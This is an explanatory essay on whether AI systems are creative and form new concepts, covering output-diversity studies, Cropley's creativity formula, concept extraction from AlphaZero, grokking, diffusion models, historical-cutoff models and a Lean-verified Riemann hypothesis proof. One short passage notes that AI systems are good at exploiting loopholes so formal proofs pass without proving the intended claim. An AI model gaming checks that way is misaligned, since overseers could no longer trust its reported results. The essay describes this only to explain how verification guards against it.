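The trial does not show how good AI ideas are now, because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The agent also had no chance to learn from the experiments, though neither did the people who contributed ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes this learning as unfinished work and calls for systems that use experimental results to improve their next ideas. The trial also excluded ambitious ideas because each project had to be feasible within three months, so it tested what Kuhn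 called normal science, which is also where human researchers spend most of their time.

### Original answers in a narrow set

Ratings of single answers can't detect when many answers are alike. If forty wedding guests each give a beehive, someone rating one present at a time would still find each of them original. The word test has the same limitation, because it measures distances between words within a list and never between lists.

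In the study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant". GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Shen's team drew 1,000 words at random from the human answers and another 1,000 from the models' answers. HKU Bulletin reports that the human sample contained 577 different words, compared with 181 in the models' sample.

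Asking a model the same question 500 times in fresh conversations is arguably less like asking 500 people than like asking one person who forgets each time, and she might also say "elephant" every time. The repetition therefore proves little about whether a model can ever reach an unusual idea. GPT-4 repeated itself less, and scored higher, at more random settings. But if millions of people ask the same model for ideas, the whole set of answers they get matters more than whether any single answer is unusual.

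In research, for example, if ten laboratories try ten different approaches to a problem, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, compared with 10% if they all try the same approach.

Using AI models can also make people's writing less varied. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI system and some without. Readers liked the assisted stories better on average, and the less creative writers improved the most, but the assisted stories were also more alike.

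*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of such sameness. The researchers had more than 70 models each answer 100 realistic, open-ended requests, 50 times per request. They turned each answer into a list of numbers and measured the similarity between answers on a scale where 1 means practically identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company both answered "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

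In their most striking example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The answers, plotted on a plane, formed two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models and eleven more topics. Every topic produced more than two groups. Projecting the answers onto a plane had hidden most of the differences between them. When the researchers had another model label what each answer compared time to, 80.5% of answers mentioned a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver (some answers offered several comparisons). Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics, so it made answers look more alike than they usually are.

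Their more damaging objection concerns the figure of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues compared it with scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, a comparison they acknowledge isn't matched. "Time is a river" and "time is a pickpocket" express different ideas, but they share a subject and most of their words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. But nobody had asked people for metaphors about time, and most of them might also compare it to a river.

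Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to have ruled one out. Four in five answers used the same river metaphor, which is a lot of repetition by any standard. The word tests, which do have a human baseline, make it more likely that people would have varied more. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) also supports this, using a newer model. It compared the uses that 241 people found for a brick or a knife with equally long lists from GPT-5-mini, and reports that good human answers fall in semantic areas that the model's answers don't cover.

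The narrowness is at least partly a tendency to repeat common answers rather than an inability to produce others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the wording of the request reliably made answers more varied, and the rarer metaphors, such as "glacier" instead of the usual "river," had appeared even without special wording.

### Cropley's mathematical ceiling

David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, believes that the limitation is built in. In November 2025 he published an argument in the Journal of Creative Behaviour that language models can't rise above a certain level of creativity. His preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, starts from the usual definition, on which a creative product must be both novel and effective. If N and E measure these qualities from 0 to 1, creativity is their product:

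C = N × E

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability p. A probable word fits the context, so Cropley counts it as effective, and an improbable one is novel. The argument amounts to setting E = p and N = 1 − p, which gives

C = p(1 − p)

After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" might have a probability of 0.9 and therefore a creativity score of 0.09. A word with a probability of 0.1 would also score 0.09, because its greater novelty is offset by its lower effectiveness. The product of novelty and effectiveness peaks at 0.25, when the word's probability is 0.5. ScienceBlog's *Why Machines Can't Match Our Wildest Ideas* reports this figure as the ceiling, which Cropley places at the threshold between amateur and professional creativity.

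The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on the two substitutions. Together they make novelty and effectiveness add up to 1, so any gain in one is a loss in the other. Under that assumption, nothing could score above 0.25. If we calculated the probability of each word in a great poem given the words before it, the formula would cap the poet's score at 0.25 too. Cropley needs a reason beyond the formula for why the trade-off applies to machines but not to poets.

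The score also depends on whether the formula is applied to single words or to the whole story. Suppose a model writes a 200-word story in which every word had a probability of 0.9. Scored word by word, the story gets a low 0.09. But the probability of the whole story is 0.9 to the power of 200, or less than one in a billion. The formula therefore rates the whole story as almost perfectly novel but almost completely ineffective, which puts its creativity at practically zero even if it is a good story. Scoring word by word can miss novelty too, since most novelists build new plots entirely out of predictable words.

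Besides, a word that is probable for the model need not be familiar to people. Probability and familiarity roughly coincide in a model trained only to imitate human writing, which fits Cropley's assumptions best. Developers now train many models further, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. This training raises the probability of steps that work, whether or not people often write them. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example, although it isn't a language model. Its training made some new variations probable that were effective in the game and unknown to human players.

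Agents fit the formula even less well, because they can test what they produce. If only one in a thousand of a model's proposals is both new and useful, a single proposal will almost certainly disappoint. But an agent that generates 10,000 proposals and has a reliable test will almost certainly find at least one good one, and the test makes the result more effective without making it less novel. The agent's success then depends on how good the test is. The agent in the 2024 trial also chose from thousands of ideas, but it ranked them without trying them, and its choices did badly when people tried them.

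Cropley allows an exception to his ceiling. The University of South Australia (2025) quotes him as saying that expert-level creativity would need "new architecture capable of generating ideas not tied to past statistical patterns". If a model with a test attached counts as a new architecture, his ceiling doesn't apply to it. If it doesn't count, his formula leaves out the test, which does the selecting.

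The word test scores hardly support his explanation of why models fall short, because random nouns, each very improbable in its place, score as well as the models do. The results do appear to fit his conclusion, since models score near or above the average person but below the best, and this may be why his argument sounded convincing.

### What ratings can show about new concepts

A concept supports inferences about new cases, but none of these tests requires such inferences. Nobody reasons with the list "microscope, elephant, ocean" after the program scores it. Answering "paperweight" as a use for a brick is a little closer to using a concept, since someone who sees why a brick would hold down papers can infer that a flat stone would too. But she already had the concept of a heavy object, and a test that ends with the answer "paperweight" doesn't show whether she or a model could make that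 inference.

Scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of whether a system forms concepts. The random program scored well, and Darwin, who did form new concepts, might have scored poorly on a question about bricks. Divergent-thinking scores correlate somewhat with creative achievement in people, but researchers would have to establish that link separately for machines. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) examines this question and finds evidence of what its subtitle calls "jagged creativity".

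Ratings are better evidence about combinational creativity in Boden's sense. Models often combine familiar ideas in ways that people rate as more original than the average person's, which counts against the view that models can only repeat the most common combinations. But it is hard to be sure that a model made a given combination itself. A clever use for a brick, for example, may come from somebody's answer in the training data. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a 2026 review, points out that the classic tests are older than the models and that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the training data included the tests.

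The research-idea trial comes closest to testing for new concepts, because people carried out the ideas. Reviewers could see whether a method helped, but they scored each project by itself and didn't ask whether any of it applied to a different problem.

An experiment on concepts would need a different design. Researchers could invent a set of objects, so that no training data describes them, and make the objects' behaviour depend on a grouping that has no name. They could show the same examples to people and to a model, then ask both to predict how objects of an unseen kind would behave, in a task where the grouping would help. The predictions would be right or wrong, so nobody would have to rate them for originality.

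## Concepts found inside trained networks

Creativity tests evaluate a system only by its answers, but researchers can also read every number inside a trained network. Working out what those numbers mean is usually hard.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. If it wins partly by using ideas that human players lack, researchers might be able to find those ideas in its network and teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a version of which appeared in PNAS in 2025. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. It must also be teachable to another player, who can then use it in new positions.

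### Locating a concept in AlphaZero

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers. The list has 16,384 entries in the layer that Schut and colleagues relied on most. They assumed a concept corresponds to a direction, which is another list of the same length. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results.

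Before each move, AlphaZero searches many possible continuations, chooses one and rejects the others. Schut and colleagues supposed that a concept might explain the choice. They looked for a direction on which the chosen continuation scores higher than the rejected ones at each move, or lower if the plan is to prevent something. Many directions may meet this condition, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

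Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and they were (5, 2, 1) for the chosen continuation and (1, 2, 4) for a rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives them scores of 5 and 1. The direction (1, 0, −1) also scores the chosen continuation higher, at 4 to −3, but it uses two numbers where one is enough.

A direction found this way could be an accident, so Schut and colleagues tried the method on concepts people had already labelled. The directions ranked new positions correctly 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92% for strategic themes from a set of puzzles, but only 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program. The researchers also shifted the network's activity along the direction for a theme, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme. This matters because a network can contain information it never uses.

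### Filtering for teachability and novelty

To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose the latest version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Since any extra training might help, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The students trained on the concept improved much more on unseen examples of it. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

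Schut and colleagues took two precautions to find concepts that were new to people. They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, to find ideas the program had learned late. They also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from games between top human players. In the main layer, the network's activity varied in 7,857 independent directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% more. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from each set of directions. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many they used, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

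This filter is weaker than the word "novel" suggests. It compares a concept with the games people have played, not with everything they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it in tournaments because it is too risky. A concept could also pass because it is rarer in human games, even if it does appear in them.

### Four grandmasters before and after

Schut and colleagues then recruited four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

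| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52. All four improved, but that would happen by luck one time in sixteen if each had been as likely to get worse as to get better. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

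A more serious problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no comparison group. Players who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might also have improved, by learning what kind of move it tends to play. The later puzzles may also have been easier, since Schut and colleagues concede that difficulty varied. However, the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

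In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where an enemy pawn can drive it away, then retreats it to a square it could have reached at once. The grandmaster moved it there directly. The detour tempts Black to advance the pawn, which weakens the king's defences, a trick that strong players already know. Schut and colleagues thought the later moves might be new. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and then keeps developing the other pieces, which works only because that pawn has moved. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions, and in two of four afterwards.

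Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break players' usual principles. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant, for instance by giving less weight to the value of the pieces. This sounds like what Boden calls combinational creativity, with different priorities. AlphaZero still meets a reasonable standard for having a concept, since the directions apply to positions that weren't used to find them, and people had given it only the rules. The study is therefore good evidence that a machine can form a concept nobody taught it, but weaker evidence that the concept was new to humanity.

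### A network that rediscovered trigonometry

An older and much smaller case is easier to understand completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic people use for clock time. Five hours after nine o'clock, for example, is two o'clock. The network's task used 113 hours instead of twelve, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible addition problems, and they trained it on 30% of them. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

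The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered nearly all the other sums correctly too.

The network had come to represent each number as an angle. On an ordinary clock, nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it needs a way of combining them. For two numbers a and b, it uses the identity

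cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Here w is the angle between one number and the next. For each possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single value of w, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network therefore uses five values, which take the numbers from 0 to 112 round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

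Nanda and colleagues confirmed this explanation by deleting parts of the network's activity. The network's performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. They also found that the method had developed gradually while the network still appeared to be memorising. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as the memorised answers faded.

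The network rediscovered these identities, which mathematicians have known for centuries, but they were new to the network and nobody had supplied them. People did contribute a general preference for small weights by penalising large ones during training, which is much less than teaching the network trigonometry. Without some such penalty, the network never got beyond memorising.

The network had a reusable way of relating numbers that gave correct answers for thousands of unseen sums, but only for this one task. It could not have used the trigonometric identities to find the height of a tree, as a student who knows trigonometry could.

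Similar networks don't always find the solution a person would expect. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods that researchers found in networks trained to add hours. The "Clock" method resembles the way people read a clock. The "Pizza" method was unfamiliar, though people could understand it once they had found it. The Pizza method is a better candidate for something new to humanity, although few people would have much use for it.

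### New pictures from old patches

A network can also produce new things without forming any new concept. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, and they generate a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) begin *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* by noting that a model that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce pictures from its training data, which makes the new pictures puzzling.

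At each step, a perfect model would estimate which training picture the noisy image came from and move the image towards the most likely candidates. As the image got closer to one of them, the model would consider that one more probable and move the image more strongly towards it, until the image became an exact copy. Anything original must therefore come from the model's failure to meet its training objective.

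Kamb and Ganguli identify two reasons for the failure in a simple type of network. Each part of the image changes only in response to nearby pixels, and the network applies the same rule everywhere. One patch can therefore come to resemble part of one training picture while a distant patch comes to resemble part of another, and a patch can end up in a different place from where it was in the training picture. The result is a mosaic in which neighbouring patches fit together. If a picture consisted of four patches, and each could come from any of 1,000 training pictures, there would be a trillion combinations before ruling out those that don't fit.

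Kamb and Ganguli turned this into equations that predict the picture a model will produce from a given starting noise. They compared the predictions with the output of trained models on four collections of small images, including handwritten digits and faces. The typical match, measured by r², was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The theory also explains why such models sometimes draw people with the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process, each patch depends only on its immediate surroundings, so nothing controls the total number of limbs.

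A model that had the concept of a human body could infer that a third arm was a mistake. These models can make new pictures, but the mechanism doesn't require that concept and is an almost pure example of combinational creativity.

These results do not show that all AI works this way, because Kamb and Ganguli studied small models without attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence one another. When they tested their theory on models with attention, the typical match fell to 0.77 on one collection of photographs. They suggest that attention helps combine the patches into coherent objects.

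### Training a model on the past

AlphaZero's ideas are about chess, and the adding network found something already known. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can produce revolutionary scientific concepts. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard a system that succeeded as AGI.

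In *LLMs can't jump*, his colleague Zahavy (2026) gives a reason to expect failure. He argues that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, and that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by compressing them into patterns. Einstein did have few observations, but he also had much theory to work from. A model trained on everything written up to 1911 would have the same theory, including Einstein's own early papers on gravity and acceleration. The test is therefore easier than it sounds, because Einstein had already done part of the work.

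Several groups have trained models on old text, though mostly for other purposes, such as studying history. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which learned only from books published between 1880 and 1914. It imitated the style of the period better than a modern model did, but what it wrote was less coherent. In 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a larger model trained on text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM and compared it with several others:

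| Model | Text up to | School science questions correct | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 23.9% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 27.9% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 35.6% | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The science questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would get about 25% of them right. Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than Talkie, scored 51.6%. The wording may put the old models at a disadvantage, since TypewriterLM did better on a different test after Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions in older prose. Even so, a model that scores little better than chance on school science is very unlikely to derive relativity, and its failure would be weak evidence of what a stronger model could do.

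It may be impossible to train a much stronger model in the same way, because nobody can produce more text from before 1911. TypewriterLM's training data contained 54 billion tokens, all in English, but Einstein and many of the physicists he read wrote in German.

GPT-1900 comes closest to an attempt at Hassabis's test. Its developer, Michael Hla, trained it further on physics texts and then put it through a stage he calls "discovery RL", in which the model learns from rewards. Despite its name, the standard version includes some data from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, and Hla made a separate version to exclude it. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the basis for the physics models, gives a cutoff of 1905 for the physics texts. Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in 1900 and Hendrik Lorentz published much of the mathematics of special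 relativity in 1904, so a model trained on that work would have much less left to discover.

### Keeping later knowledge out

Scanned copies of old books often contain newer text, such as library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses. Luo and colleagues removed what they could find of this and built TypewriterLM's vocabulary from the old texts alone. Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce modern text, because developers usually use answers written by a modern AI system, as Hla did. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from documents written before 1913 and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

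TypewriterLM nevertheless contained some information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this information to journals and other series that the library had dated by their first volume, so volumes published decades later passed the filter.

The low figures for later events in the table are weak evidence against leakage, because a model that recalls only 6% of the events it was supposed to learn about will probably fail to recall most of the leaked ones too. Talkie scored zero on later events, yet Luo and colleagues note that it could name the American president in 1936.

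Researchers also measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from different years. If the cutoff worked, this probability should be lower for later events. Luo and colleagues found such a drop in the historical models but not in a modern one. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, shows why this evidence is weak. The model's probabilities fell gradually, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles in its training data mostly stopped at 1820. More worryingly, probabilities fell by a similar amount in a model whose training data included one of the histories used for the test.

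The question can also leak the answer. If an examiner asks a model whose training data ends in 1900 what would follow if light had the same speed for every observer, she has already supplied one of Einstein's main assumptions.

Another approach is to use a modern model and disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate famous results as puzzles without the field's technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested the effect of a disguise by asking an OpenAI model which of two rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, reinterpreted the problem. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names but only 48% with neutral ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

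Part of the advantage from names probably came from their meaning rather than from the model's memory of the history, since the model also scored 83% with names on two episodes that the researchers had made up. The disguise failed completely for relativity, where the model was right every time because it could recognize the theory from the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2), whatever the symbols were called.

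Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 testing models on recent discoveries that should not be in their training data. Researchers could then use the strongest models available and would avoid the shortage of old text. They would still have to check that no early report of the discovery was in the training data, and they would need a recent discovery that required a new concept, which few discoveries do.

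## Discoveries in mathematics and science credited to AI

In 2026 AI companies announced a series of results that were new, as far as anyone knew. Researchers don't need to hide the answer from a model when a problem is unsolved, but they still have to work out how much of the discovery was the machine's own, which has been difficult since the 1970s.

### Three early programs

Douglas Lenat described the program AM (Automated Mathematician) in his 1976 thesis at Stanford. It started with about 115 concepts from elementary set theory and some 250 rules of thumb for changing them and judging which results were interesting. One rule was to examine extreme cases. After AM reached the concept of divisors, it applied this rule to numbers with very few divisors and so arrived at the primes, which have exactly two. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum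 of two primes, but did not prove it.

Lenat had written the rules of thumb himself, and during a run he could name a concept he recognised, which made AM explore it further. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that AM did less than Lenat had claimed in his thesis. In the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM succeeded because its concepts were short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to such a program often gives another meaningful concept.

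EURISKO, Lenat's next program, could also change its own rules of thumb. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of a space battle game, and won. He had regularly reviewed its results and thrown out the poor ones. He credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program, and thought neither could have won alone.

BACON, which Pat Langley and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. Suppose it had data on three imaginary planets:

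| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Langley's program BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law from two columns of data: each planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P). D and P rise together, so BACON takes their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. Kepler took years to find this law, but he had to work out which quantities to compare, whereas Langley gave BACON the right ones.

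A later version came closer to forming a concept. Langley gave it the currents that several batteries produced in several wires, identifying the batteries and wires only by letters. The program assigned each wire a number that worked with every battery. Physicists call this number the wire's conductance. It supports new inferences, because if one wire carries twice as much current as another with one battery, it should also do so with the next. But Langley and his colleagues had also written the rule for when the program should invent such numbers.

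We can't tell from the result alone how much credit any of these programs deserved. For a claimed discovery, we also need to ask:

1. Who chose the problem?
2. Who supplied the key idea?
3. Who checked the result?
4. Did a reusable concept come out of it?

BACON's designers chose its problems and supplied most of the ideas, and physicists had long since checked the laws it found. But the program produced a reusable concept, so a machine can deserve credit for that even when it deserves very little for choosing the problem, supplying the ideas or checking the result.

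### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result credited to AI concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula gives an estimate of about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), which is only 129 too many. If Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is true, such errors always stay small. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the hypothesis would limit the error to about 550 for primes below a million. Below a trillion, where there are about 37.6 billion primes, the limit would be about 1.1 million.

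The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other points all have a real part of ½.

Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the number of primes below x, and the ripple grows roughly like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. When x is a million, x^0.5 is 1,000 but x^0.9 is about 250,000. A single zero with a real part above 0.5 would eventually make the estimate much worse. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, but they can't check them all because there are infinitely many.

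People had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a problem long before any AI system worked on it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. In the summer of 2026, somebody at Anthropic asked Claude to attempt it. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had unintentionally produced a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, called this result significant progress on a related problem.

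On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. Instead of a paper, he released 175,187 files of computer code, with about 17 million lines and no comments (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

### Who supplied the key idea

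Alpöge's argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. This version concerns the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system, such as the hours of a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, for example, the number of solutions to y² = x³ + x + 1 must be within 21 of 113. That limit of 21 is twice the square root of 113, rounded down, and a square root also appears in Schoenfeld's limit for the primes.

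Stepanov's method uses an extra polynomial that is zero several times at every solution. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3, and its derivative is also zero there. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

Whole numbers have no derivative, so it was unclear what could replace the repeated zeros. Alpöge's proof uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which acts roughly like one repetition of a zero. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different group of symmetries. For primes up to X, the length of the chain grows like √X, so it would be on the order of a thousand for primes up to a million.

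Reports differ on who thought of the chain. Maier writes that Alpöge credits it to Claude. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says that he found the chain himself and that Claude worked out how long it needed to be.

Alpöge's own words don't fully support either version. In the passages of the note that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that ideas from a simplified "toy" problem "led us to examine chaining theta lifts". He could mean that he proposed it, that Claude did, or that it came out of their exchange. He attributes only the length, √X, to Claude by name, then adds, "And yet, what else could it be?", which suggests that it looked natural in hindsight.

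Claude contributed much more than the length. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting and that "tens" of such moments followed. He admits in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". This admission is better evidence of Claude's contribution than his praise, because he can hardly have supplied detailed steps he doesn't yet understand. But it doesn't show who thought of the chain.

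Another AI system may deserve some of the credit. According to thezvi, the timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge describes one of the ideas in his toy problem as already "new and shocking", but the quoted passages don't give its origin. Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing the conversations from those six weeks.

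### What the computer check covers

Reviewers used to check long proofs by reading them, with mixed success. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof in 1998 that spheres cannot be packed more tightly than greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, twelve referees were only "99%" sure it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, and finished in 2014.

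Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language made for such checks. A small part of Lean, the kernel, tests each step against fixed rules of logic. The test requires no understanding of the argument, and its result doesn't depend on whether the author is a person, an AI system or a company with a financial interest in the result. This is useful here because the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut.

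Lean's kernel can accept a proof that doesn't prove what its author says it does. Someone could "prove" that all swans are white by defining a swan as a white bird. AI systems are good at finding such loopholes, and Lean itself has had a bug that let people prove false statements. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out tests for claims of this kind in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on his Xena blog eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

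On 21 November, volunteers applied these tests in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certified that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code runs without errors and proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. They expressed "full confidence" in the result.

The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version of the hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted the wording to suit their proof. The volunteers also used two separate tools to compare the statement with Alpöge's theorem.

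To guard against bugs in Lean, they ran several kernels written by different programmers in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a mistake in one kernel is unlikely to appear in all the others. Two of the kernels come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result, provided set theory is sound. According to Maier, a few of the longest checks were still running on 22 November, but no check had rejected the proof.

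Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions describe primes in patterns such as 3, 7, 11, 19, 23, which all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis, but the generalised version has also passed mechanical checks, in a public record kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. Maier cautions that mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, which Alpöge has not proved.

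A physics graduate student, Jennifer Nielsen, said on the day of the announcement that the proof had a potentially fatal flaw, and her claim spread widely among AI sceptics. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that experts think the proof has held up. Someone who still doubts it needs to find an error that every kernel missed or a fault in Mathlib's short definition, not just object that nobody has read the 17 million lines.

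### A correct proof that nobody can explain yet

The check shows that the hypothesis is true but not why. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). He added that no human fully understands the proof yet. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called Alpöge's note messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before publishing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. In Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the achievement to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter.

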